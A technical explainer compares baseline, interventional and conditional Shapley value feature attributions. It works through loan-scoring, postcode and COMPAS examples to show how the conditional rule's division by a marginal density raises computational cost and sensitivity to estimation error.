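# Conditional-expectation and baseline-interventional Shapley values: computational cost and division by the marginal density

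## Shapley values and the ways to leave a feature out

Feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 80, while the average applicant scores 50. An attribution divides the 30 extra points among the applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job. A feature that raised the score gets a positive number, and one that lowered it gets a negative number. Loan decisions are a standard example in this literature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out that rejected applicants may want to know why the bank refused them and what they would have to change.

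The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's payoff among its members, is a popular way to split a model's output among its features. Applying it to a model requires a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. Game theory does not supply this rule, and researchers use several. The conditional rule averages the model's output over the unknown features given the known ones, which involves dividing one probability density by another. The baseline and interventional rules copy the unknown features from reference inputs and need no division. The choice of rule affects both the attributions and how hard they are to compute.

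### The Shapley formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee is credited with the average extra profit they bring to the possible groups of colleagues.

For a model, the players are the d features, and N is the set of all of them. The explicand is the particular input x whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known and held at the explicand's values; the remaining features are out of coalition and count as unknown. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is then

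$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to the coalition S: how much v changes when i becomes known as well. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S precede i when all d features are put in a random order. There are d! orders altogether, and in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them the features in S come first, then i, then the rest. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v when feature i joins, over all orders. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) writes the same weight as 1/d divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| that leave out i, so each of the d possible coalition sizes gets a total weight of 1/d, and the weights sum to one.

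Some invented numbers for the loan applicant make this concrete.

| Known features | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| income | 62 |
| debt | 56 |
| job | 53 |
| income, debt | 74 |
| income, job | 65 |
| debt, job | 59 |
| income, debt, job | 80 |

Income adds 12 points when nothing else is known, 18 when debt is known, 12 when years in the job are known, and 21 when both are. With three features, the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so income receives 4 + 3 + 2 + 7 = 16 points. The same arithmetic gives debt 10 points and years in the job 4.

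These add up to 30, and not by luck. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give the short proof. In any one order of joining, the changes in v run from v(∅) to v(N) and all the values in between cancel. Each order therefore hands out exactly v(N) − v(∅), and so does the average over orders:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

This is the efficiency property. The dummy property requires φ_i = 0 for any feature i that contributes nothing, meaning that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics combines both properties into one axiom, which requires any group of players that accounts for all of the value to share all of it. The formula above is the only one that satisfies these two properties together with symmetry (players who always contribute equally receive equal amounts) and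 linearity (the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions).

That uniqueness is the usual argument for Shapley values, but it applies only once v is fixed. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list a series of published methods that all apply the Shapley formula but give very different answers for the same model, because each defines v differently. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

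### What a model outputs when features are missing

The bank's model supplies only one of the eight numbers in the table, the 80 in the last row, because a trained model f is a function of a complete input. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies income, debt and years in the job by three coefficients, so it has no output for an applicant whose debt is unknown. Filling in the other seven rows requires a rule for handling missing features.

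Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 explanation methods and found that all of them simulate removing features. Some substitute a neutral value, some average over a distribution of values, and others train a separate model for each subset of features. Separate training gives a number for every coalition, but it requires up to 2^d models, and the result describes those models more than the one the bank uses. Most of the debate is therefore about how to fill in the missing values in the original model's input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution and set out three standard versions. Below, x_S denotes the explicand's values on the coalition, S̄ the features outside the coalition, and x′ a reference input.

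The single-baseline value function uses one fixed reference input:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

It is the score of a hybrid applicant who has the explicand's values on S and the reference applicant's values everywhere else.

The interventional value function averages this over many reference inputs drawn from the data distribution D:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

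The interventional value of a set of known features is the model's average score after the explicand's values for those features replace the values of every applicant on file, whether or not the resulting combinations are plausible.

The conditional value function is the model's expected output given that the features in S take the explicand's values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S}.$$

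The conditional expectation for a feature subset S is the average score among applicants who share the explicand's values for the features in S. This average is an integral of the score weighted by the conditional density, which equals the joint density divided by the marginal density p(x_S).

The baseline rule is the interventional rule with a single background row. In practice D is a finite set of background rows, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that the interventional value function is the average of one single-baseline value function per row, so by linearity its Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values. Averaging is useful because a single baseline can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that includes gender, explained against a baseline of all zeros. Gender gets an attribution of 0 for a male explicand if male is coded as 0, but −10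 for the same man in an equivalent model that codes male as 1.

Interventional values treat the absent features as independent of the known features, but not of one another. A background row supplies its debt and its years in the job together, so the values keep any relation between those two in the data. Merrick and Taly contrast this with QII, an older method that draws each absent feature separately and so removes those relations too.

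All three rules agree on the full coalition, where v(N) = f(x). On the empty coalition, the single-baseline rule gives f(x′), while the interventional and conditional rules give the average prediction. Interventional and conditional values therefore divide the same total, 30 points in the loan example, and can differ only in how they split it among the features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two are equal when the features are independent, because knowing x_S then gives no information about the other features.

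The conditional and interventional rules differ when features are dependent. Suppose the coalition contains only a high income. The conditional rule averages over the debts of high earners, while the interventional rule averages over everybody's debts. If the model also used age, the interventional rule could combine the explicand's thirty years in one job with an age of 22 from a background row. The model still scores such an off-data input, one that the data make very unlikely or impossible, and that score enters the average.

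The meaning of the dummy property also depends on the rule for leaving features out. Suppose the bank's model ignores postcode, but applicants from the explicand's postcode tend to have high incomes. Under the conditional rule, learning the postcode raises the expected income and with it the expected score, so v({postcode}) exceeds v(∅) and postcode receives credit. Under the interventional rule, changing the postcode never changes the model's output, so its attribution is zero. The conditional values still satisfy Shapley's dummy axiom, because the axiom is about v and postcode contributes to v. But they violate a stronger requirement, which Sundararajan and Najmi also call Dummy, that a feature the model does not use must get no credit.

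Conditional-expectation Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to that feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues find this behaviour useful because it can reveal that a model depends on an excluded sensitive feature through features correlated with it.

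### Three meanings of "marginal", and several names for each rule

The word "marginal" has three different meanings here. A marginal contribution is the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which every Shapley method uses. A marginal density is the density of some of the features alone, after summing or integrating the joint density over the others. "Marginal Shapley values" is another name for interventional values, because the interventional rule draws the out-of-coalition features from their own marginal distribution and ignores x_S. Despite their name, marginal Shapley values do not involve division by the marginal density p(x_S), but conditional Shapley values do.

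Papers use different names for the rules. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), for instance, sorts them by whether the inputs stay on the "manifold", the region where real data lie.

| Shapley values | Other names |
|---|---|
| baseline | BShap (Sundararajan and Najmi); the values of single-reference games (Merrick and Taly) |
| interventional | marginal (Heskes and colleagues); random-baseline (Sundararajan and Najmi); off-manifold (*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*) |
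| conditional | observational (Chen, Janizek and colleagues); CES, for conditional expectations Shapley (Sundararajan and Najmi); on-manifold (*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*) |

The name "interventional" goes back to the causal reading in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), where the intervention changes the numbers fed into the program and not the applicant's life. Raising someone's real income might well change their debts, but overwriting the income field in a form leaves the debt field as it was. Heskes and colleagues study interventions on the real-world features and call the result causal Shapley values to distinguish the two.

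"SHAP" is the most ambiguous name, and has been since the paper that introduced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) as the conditional expectation of the model's output, then derives the other two value functions as approximations to it, in two optional steps that simplify computation. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation reduces to an average over the out-of-coalition features without conditioning on x_S, which is the interventional rule. If the model is also linear, the average reduces to a single evaluation with the unknown features set to their means, which is the single-baseline rule with the mean as reference.

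Later papers cite different steps of that derivation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites Lundberg and Lee for the interventional value function, which it calls the most common one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites the same paper for the conditional value function, which it calls standard. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function, which Lundberg and Lee treat as an approximation to the conditional one, is the correct definition.

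A reader who finds "SHAP values" in a paper cannot tell from the name which v produced them. The documentation of the SHAP package's explainer for tree models lists an interventional setting, a "tree path dependent" setting, and an automatic choice between them. Recent releases default to the interventional rule, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026). Gnasso works on the conditional rule but does not present it as the only defensible one, and holds that the two rules estimate different quantities.

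### Two separate costs

Shapley values are hard to compute because there are many coalitions and because v(S) can be hard to obtain for even one coalition S. These two difficulties are largely unrelated, and Chen, Covert and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they handle each.

There are 2^d coalitions of d features, whichever rule is used. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, twenty give about a million, and thirty give more than a billion. For some models, including linear models and trees, algorithms can use the model's structure to avoid enumerating the coalitions. For an arbitrary model, the usual approach is to sample. One method draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's marginal contributions. Each order requires d + 1 values of v and gives one marginal contribution per feature. The intermediate values cancel when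 these contributions are summed, so even a rough estimate adds up to the correct total. KernelSHAP, proposed by Lundberg and Lee, instead samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values.

How well a sampling method works depends on the data. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several samplers on tree ensembles for three datasets. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest. On the dataset with 280 features, the fastest methods could draw more samples for the features whose contributions varied most. The comparison used baseline Shapley values because v(S) is then exact, so any error must come from the sampling.

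The three rules differ in how much computation one v(S) takes. The single-baseline rule runs the model once. The interventional rule runs it once per background row, so 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions require 102,400 runs. That may be slow, but every run is an ordinary prediction, and the average is an unbiased estimate if the rows are a random sample of the data.

The conditional rule requires the expected output given x_S, which is a different function for each coalition and is not contained in the model or the data file. Analysts have to estimate it, either by modelling the distribution of the unknown features given x_S and sampling from it, or by training a regression to predict the model's output from the known features. Both methods generally introduce errors, and outside of synthetic data there is no known true value to check the estimates against. Sampling more coalitions does not reduce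 these errors, because it only brings the answer closer to the Shapley values of the estimated v.

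## Why the conditional rule divides by a marginal density: a four-cell example

The conditional value of a coalition is one sum over the unknown features divided by another. A table of four probabilities shows the effect of this division.

### One integral divided by another

Call any set of values for the out-of-coalition features a completion, and write it as x′. Its conditional density is p(x_S, x′) / p(x_S). The denominator is the same for every completion, so it moves outside the integral that defines the conditional value function:

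$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \frac{\int f(x_S, x')\, p(x_S, x')\, dx'}{p(x_S)}, \qquad p(x_S) = \int p(x_S, x')\, dx'.$$

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, write the conditional value in this form and point out that p(x_S) requires marginalising over all the out-of-coalition features. Both integrals use the same joint density over the same completions, but only the numerator includes the model's output. For discrete features the integrals become sums.

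Dividing by the marginal density turns a total into an average. Without the division, v(S) would shrink whenever the coalition contained unusual values, regardless of the model's output for them (Yeh and colleagues propose a different value function that deliberately drops the denominator). The denominator is 1 for the empty coalition, and for the full coalition it cancels, leaving f(x). Every other coalition needs its own marginal density.

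### The same value as a weighted interventional average

Multiplying and dividing by p(x′), the marginal density of the completion, gives a form that is easier to compare with the interventional rule:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\bigl[w_S(x')\, f(x_S, x')\bigr], \qquad w_S(x') = \frac{p(x_S, x')}{p(x_S)\,p(x')}.$$

The weight w_S is the density ratio. It is above 1 for completions that are more common alongside x_S than in the data as a whole, and below 1 for less common ones. An impossible combination, such as the 22-year-old with thirty years in one job, gets weight 0.

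The interventional rule sets every weight to 1, so the impossible applicant counts as much as any other. Chen and colleagues describe this rule as breaking the dependence between the features in S and the rest, which in this formula means replacing the density ratio with 1.

The weights always average to 1, because the integral of p(x_S, x′) over all completions is p(x_S). The gap between the two rules is therefore a covariance:

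$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) - v_{\text{int}}(S) = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(w_S(x'),\, f(x_S, x')\bigr).$$

If the features are independent, every weight is 1 and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when the features are dependent but the model's output does not vary with the unknown ones.

### The four-cell table

Suppose the bank's model uses two yes-or-no features. Feature x₁ is 1 for applicants with a high income, and x₂ is 1 for applicants from a particular postcode. The model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, so f = x₁, and the postcode has no effect on it. The two features are strongly related in the data:

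| | In the postcode (x₂ = 1) | Elsewhere (x₂ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (x₁ = 1) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Low income (x₁ = 0) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) generates such tables with a fair coin. x₁ is the coin's outcome, and x₂ is the same outcome with probability q and the opposite one otherwise. Setting q = 0.9 gives the numbers above.

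The explicand is a high earner from the postcode, (1, 1). If only the postcode is known, income can be high or low, with joint probabilities 0.45 and 0.05. The numerator is 1 × 0.45 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.45. The denominator is the postcode's marginal probability, 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so the conditional value is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The interventional value is the average over everyone's income, 0.5. The baseline value is 0, because the reference input (0, 0) has a low income.

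| | Conditional | Interventional | Baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v(income) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(postcode) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v(income, postcode) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to income | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attribution to postcode | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With two features, each attribution is the average of two marginal contributions. Under the conditional rule, income adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.3. The postcode adds 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.2.

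The conditional and interventional columns differ only in v(postcode), and the difference comes from the weights. For a high income the density ratio is 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.8, and for a low income it is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. Half of all applicants have each income level, so the conditional value is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9. Setting both weights to 1 gives the interventional value, 0.5. When only income is known, the weights are also 1.8 and 0.2, but they average to 1 and the output is 1 whatever the postcode, so both columns give 1.

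The postcode's credit depends entirely on the data. In Taufiq and colleagues' general formula, x₂ has a conditional attribution of (q − 0.5) / 2 for an explicand from the postcode. This is zero when the features are unrelated (q = 0.5) and rises to 0.25 when they always agree (q = 1). In the latter case, which Janzing and colleagues had used earlier, income also gets 0.25, so the conditional rule splits the credit equally between income, which determines the output, and the postcode, which the model never uses.

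### The effect of a rare value

Now suppose that only 2% of applicants live in the postcode, with the same mix of incomes as before:

| | In the postcode (x₂ = 1) | Elsewhere (x₂ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (x₁ = 1) | 0.018 | 0.482 | 0.50 |
| Low income (x₁ = 0) | 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.980 | 1 |

The conditional value of the postcode is 0.018 / 0.02 = 0.9, as before. For this explicand, the weights are still 1.8 and 0.2 and the attributions are still 0.3 and 0.2, so the postcode's rarity does not affect them when the probabilities are exact.

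Small errors in the probabilities change the conditional value much more when the postcode is rare. Suppose an analyst overstates P(0,1), the share of low earners in the postcode, by 0.002 and understates the share of low earners elsewhere by the same amount. The conditional value falls from 0.9 to 0.45 / 0.502, or about 0.896, in the original table, and from 0.9 to 0.018 / 0.022, or about 0.818, in the rare-postcode table. If the analyst instead understates P(0,1) by 0.002, that cell becomes zero in the rare-postcode table, and everyone in the postcode appears to have a high income.

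| | Common postcode | Rare postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Exact v(postcode) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With P(0,1) overstated by 0.002 | 0.896 | 0.818 |
| With P(0,1) understated by 0.002 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Resulting attributions to postcode | 0.198 to 0.202 | 0.159 to 0.25 |

At the upper end of the last range, the postcode gets as much credit as income, although the true attributions are 0.2 and 0.3.

The interventional value is the overall share of high earners, so this error can change it by at most 0.002. If the extra 0.002 for low earners in the postcode comes from low earners elsewhere, the value stays at 0.5. If it comes from high earners elsewhere, the value falls to 0.498. The baseline value uses no probabilities, so the error does not affect it.

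The denominator is responsible for the difference. Overstating the probability of one completion by δ, at the expense of inputs outside the coalition's values, changes the conditional value by

$$\Delta v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \frac{\delta\,\bigl[f(x_S, x') - v_{\text{cond}}(S)\bigr]}{p(x_S) + \delta}.$$

A small error of the same size changes the conditional value about 25 times as much in the rare-postcode table, because p(x_S) is 0.02 instead of 0.5. An analyst who estimates the cells by counting rows will usually make smaller absolute errors in rarer cells, which reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

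The denominator can be small even when every feature value is common. Adding a feature to a coalition usually lowers the joint probability of the coalition's values and never raises it. With 20 independent fair coin flips as features, any ten known values have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and any fifteen have a probability of about 1 in 33,000. Large coalitions matter because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. However, when few features remain unknown, the output often has little room to vary, which limits the error that wrong weights can cause.

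Yeh and colleagues give an example with continuous features in which a density estimate leads to badly wrong attributions. Three features follow independent standard normal distributions, the model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the explicand is (3, −3, 10). The output is 60 and the average output is 0, so the correct attributions are 30, 30 and 0. The analyst does not know the distribution and approximates it by placing a small Gaussian bump on every data point. No other data point has a third feature near 10, so given x₃ = 10, nearly all the estimated probability comes from the explicand's own bump, and v({3}) is near 60 instead of 0. With such values, the Shapley formula gives the irrelevant third feature about 30 points and the other two about 15 each.

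In Yeh and colleagues' simulations of this example, sampling from the density estimated with about 1,000 data points still gave the third feature more importance than the average of the other two. The third feature's share fell close to zero only with more than 10,000 points. The baseline and interventional rules gave it little importance with as few as ten.

### Counting the terms

Suppose the joint probabilities of d binary features are all known exactly. A coalition of size |S| leaves d − |S| unknown features, which have 2^(d−|S|) completions. Adding these up over all coalitions gives

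$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} 2^{\,d-|S|} = 3^d.$$

The total number of terms is 3^d because each of the d features can be known, unknown and set to 0, or unknown and set to 1. The four-cell table gives nine terms: four for the empty coalition, two for each single feature, and one for the full coalition. The single-baseline rule requires one model run per coalition, or 2^d in all.

| Binary features | Conditional rule, 3^d terms | One baseline, 2^d model runs |
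|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 1.05 million |

These brute-force counts exaggerate the gap in two ways. There are only 2^d different inputs, so a program that stores the model's outputs needs to run the model at most 2^d times under either rule. The sums also overlap, so a program that sums out one feature at a time and reuses the partial results needs d × 2^(d−1) additions for all the numerators and as many again for the denominators, or about 21 million in total for 20 features.

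The size of the table is a more serious obstacle. A table for twenty binary features has about a million cells, but one for twenty features with ten possible values each has 10^20, far more than any dataset can fill. The R package *shapr* does divide estimated joint probabilities by lower-order ones for categorical features, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) recommend this mainly for features with few levels.

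### Why data rows are enough for the interventional rule

The interventional rule also averages over the unknown features. An exact brute-force calculation goes through the same completions, so it again takes 3^d terms. The rule uses a marginal density too, p(x′), but this is the density of the unknown features, and the rule multiplies by it.

Data rows make that calculation unnecessary. A randomly chosen row is a draw from the joint distribution, and ignoring its columns for the features in S leaves a draw from the marginal distribution of the others, with no need to integrate. The average over background rows is therefore unbiased and does not involve p(x_S). For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, the standard error with 100 independent rows is at most 0.05, regardless of the number of features or how rare the explicand's values are. Jullum and colleagues include this procedure in their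 package and describe it as usually very fast because it needs no modelling, but they advise against using it to estimate conditional values.

The same rows would give the conditional value if the analyst knew each row's weight. In the four-cell table, rows with a high income would count 1.8 times and rows with a low income 0.2 times. But those weights depend on both the joint density and p(x_S), which the rows do not supply. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the rules a catch-22 because the conditional rule requires further modelling of the features and the interventional rule runs the model on off-data inputs.

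One of Jullum and colleagues' methods approximates the weights by similarity. It computes each row's distance from the explicand on the features in S, converts that distance into a weight using a Gaussian curve, and typically keeps the highest-weighted rows that together make up 95% of the total weight. It then adds up the model's outputs multiplied by their weights and divides by the sum of the weights. The method therefore still divides, with this sum in place of p(x_S). When few rows resemble the explicand, the sum is small and a handful of rows determine the result.

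The definition of the conditional value divides by the marginal density, but some estimation methods don't compute that density. For example, a regression trained on the known features estimates the ratio of the two integrals directly, without computing each one separately.

### Marginalisation as an inference problem

An analyst who has a model of the joint density can get p(x_S) by summing or integrating over the variables outside S. This is a standard task in probabilistic inference, and its difficulty depends on the form of the joint model.

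A graphical model writes the joint density as a product of factors that each involve a few features, divided by a constant that makes the total 1. The product is easy to evaluate for one complete input. But if only 30 of 100 binary features are known, their marginal is a sum over 2^70 completions, about 10^21. If the factors link the features in a chain or a tree, the unknown features can be summed out one at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to their number. For densely linked features, no efficient general method is known. Yeh and colleagues state that the unnormalised joint density is always tractable in such models, while conditional marginals in general are not.

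The constant that normalises the joint density appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional value, so it cancels. The remaining denominator normalises the density over the completions of x_S, so the conditional rule needs a separate normalising constant for each coalition instead of a single one for the joint density.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, estimate these normalising constants using two neural networks. The first outputs an unnormalised density, and the second proposes completions used to estimate the constant. The same two networks serve all coalitions, so the method doesn't need to fit a separate conditional density for each.

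Sampling can also replace the integrals in other models. Yeh and colleagues describe drawing completions uniformly and weighting each model output by its conditional density. They estimate that this takes 10 to 100 model runs per coalition, compared with one for most other value functions. An analyst who has only the joint density must also estimate the marginal density in the denominator from the same sample, and a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

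The marginal is easy to compute for some families of distributions. If the features are independent, p(x_S) is the product of the single-feature probabilities. In a naive Bayes model, where the features are independent once a class variable is known, the factors for unknown features sum to 1 and drop out. With two classes, the marginal of any set of features is therefore a sum of only two terms. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) note that marginal and conditional probabilities can be computed efficiently in these models, but prove that the Shapley values can still be hard to compute.

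Gaussian distributions are the most widely used easy case. To get the marginal distribution of x_S, one keeps the entries of the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ that belong to S and deletes the rest. The conditional distribution is also Gaussian. Its mean and covariance both use a matrix G, which holds the linear regression coefficients for predicting the unknown features from the known ones:

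$$G = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \mu_{\bar S} + G\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - G\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

A matrix inverse replaces the division by p(x_S), so there is no need to evaluate a density. The average of f over the conditional distribution still has no simple formula for most models, so Jullum and colleagues' package draws completions from that distribution and runs the model on each. By default it draws 1,000 per coalition, which takes about a million model runs for ten features.

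A marginal density that is easy to compute is only as accurate as the joint model it comes from. A Gaussian can describe real data poorly, and more flexible estimates need far more data as features are added. Taufiq and colleagues cite the rate for kernel density estimation, which places a bump on every data point. With n points and d features, the mean squared error shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving this error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature and 64 times as much with twenty.

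## Averaging over matching data rows

An analyst who doesn't know the feature probabilities can estimate a conditional value from data. The simplest estimate is the model's average output over the rows that match the explicand on every feature in S. For example, if S consists of income and postcode, and the explicand has a high income, the analyst averages the model's outputs for high earners in the explicand's postcode.

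Yeh and colleagues write this estimate as a ratio of two sums over the n rows:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x^i_S = x_S]\, f(x^i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x^i_S = x_S]}.$$

The indicator is 1 for a matching row and 0 otherwise, so the denominator is the number of matching rows. Dividing it by n gives the share of rows with the values x_S, which estimates the marginal density p(x_S). Dividing the numerator by n gives an estimate of the corresponding integral over the joint density. The two n's cancel in the ratio, and the analyst doesn't have to model the distribution.

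The method also takes little computation. Every matching row is a complete input from the data, so the analyst runs the model only on the data rows, once each, and reuses the outputs for every coalition. A dataset with 10,000 rows requires 10,000 runs, regardless of the number of features. The method's weakness is that few rows may match.

### Removing rows one feature at a time

Sundararajan and Najmi compute the Shapley values of this estimate with a short algorithm:

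1. Start with all the rows and take the model's average output.
2. Put the features in some order. For the first feature, delete every row that disagrees with the explicand on it.
3. Average the outputs of the remaining rows, and credit the change in the average to that feature.
4. Repeat with the next feature, using only the rows that are left, until no features remain.
5. Average each feature's credits over all orders, or over a random sample of them.

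Adding a feature never enlarges the matching set, because a row that agrees with the explicand on a set of features also agrees on every subset of them. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property downward closure. Each step therefore needs to check only the rows that matched at the previous step.

A small example comes from Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*. The model is f = x₁ − 2x₂, with three binary features, and the data contain each combination once except (1, 1, 0), which is impossible. The explicand is (0, 0, 0). One of the six orders goes as follows:

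| Known features | Matching rows | Average output | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | −0.43 | |
| x₃ | 3 | −0.33 | x₃: +0.10 |
| x₃, x₁ | 2 | −1 | x₁: −0.67 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0 | x₂: +1 |

Over all six orders, the attributions average −0.55 for x₁, 0.95 for x₂ and 0.03 for x₃. The model doesn't use x₃, but x₃ gets a nonzero attribution because the missing combination makes it slightly informative about the other two features. If all eight combinations were present, x₃ would get 0.

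### How fast the rows run out

Suppose the file has 10,000 rows and ten independent binary features, each split evenly between its two values. Each feature added to the coalition halves the number of matching rows. The last column gives the largest possible standard error of the average for a model with outputs between 0 and 1.

| Known features | Expected matching rows | Largest standard error |
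|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 312 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 78 | 0.057 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The error is zero in the last row because all ten matching rows are copies of the explicand. In general, the standard error is about s / √(n p(x_S)), where s is the standard deviation of the output among matching rows. The effective sample size is therefore n times the marginal density, whereas an interventional average can use all n rows for every coalition. The Shapley formula gives half its weight to marginal contributions that start from a coalition of five or more features, for which at most 312 rows match.

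Balanced binary features are a favourable case because they leave more matching rows than features with many levels. If features are independent and each has ten equally common levels, fixing four of them leaves an average of one matching row in 10,000. Dependence between features leaves more matching rows for typical explicands, whose combinations of values are common, and fewer for unusual ones.

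Matching works when there are few features with few levels. Mase and colleagues apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records of 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida. The features are race, gender, age (three groups), prior arrests (five groups), and whether the charge was a felony. They have 120 possible combinations, with an average of 44 defendants per combination. Mase and colleagues had no access to the model, but averaging over rows requires only its predictions. Race was not an input to COMPAS, yet it received a positive attribution for every Black defendant's prediction and a negative one for every White defendant's. Mase and colleagues consider credit for unused features essential in a fairness audit, though they caution that these data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

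### Equal attributions when every value is unique

The explicand is usually one of the rows in the file, so at least one row always matches. This avoids dividing by zero, but it also pulls the estimate towards the explicand's own output. If c other rows match, the estimate is on average

$$v(S) + \frac{f(x) - v(S)}{c+1}.$$

With 19 other matching rows, the estimate shifts from the true value toward f(x) by 5% of the distance between them. If no other rows match, the estimate equals f(x).

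Continuous features often leave no other matches. If nobody else in the file has exactly the explicand's income, debt or time in the job, then the explicand is the only matching row for every coalition except the empty one. The first feature in any order takes the average from v(∅) to f(x) and gets all the credit, and the later features get nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/d of the orders, so

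$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\varnothing)}{d} \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

The model affects only the total to be split among the features. For the loan applicant with 30 points to explain, income, debt and years in the job would each get 10, and any other model with the same score for the applicant and the same average would give the same split. More data would not help unless some of the new rows shared exact values with the applicant. Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate model, trained to predict the output from any subset of features, converges to the same estimate if it is flexible enough to fit the rows perfectly.

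Sundararajan and Najmi use a three-row table to show the consequence for a feature that the model ignores. The model is f = y², and ε is a small probability:

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The explicand is (5, 5). As ε approaches 0, the average output approaches (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so the two Shapley values sum to 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. Either x = 5 or y = 5 alone identifies the first row, so v({x}), v({y}) and v({x, y}) are all 25. Each feature adds 22.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 11.25, even though the model never uses x.

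The probabilities in this table are exact, and x = 5 implies y = 5, so 11.25 is the correct conditional attribution. In a file of continuous measurements, a unique income also identifies one row, but other people with nearly the same income would have different debts and scores. Counting matching rows therefore makes income appear to determine the other features perfectly, only because the file is finite.

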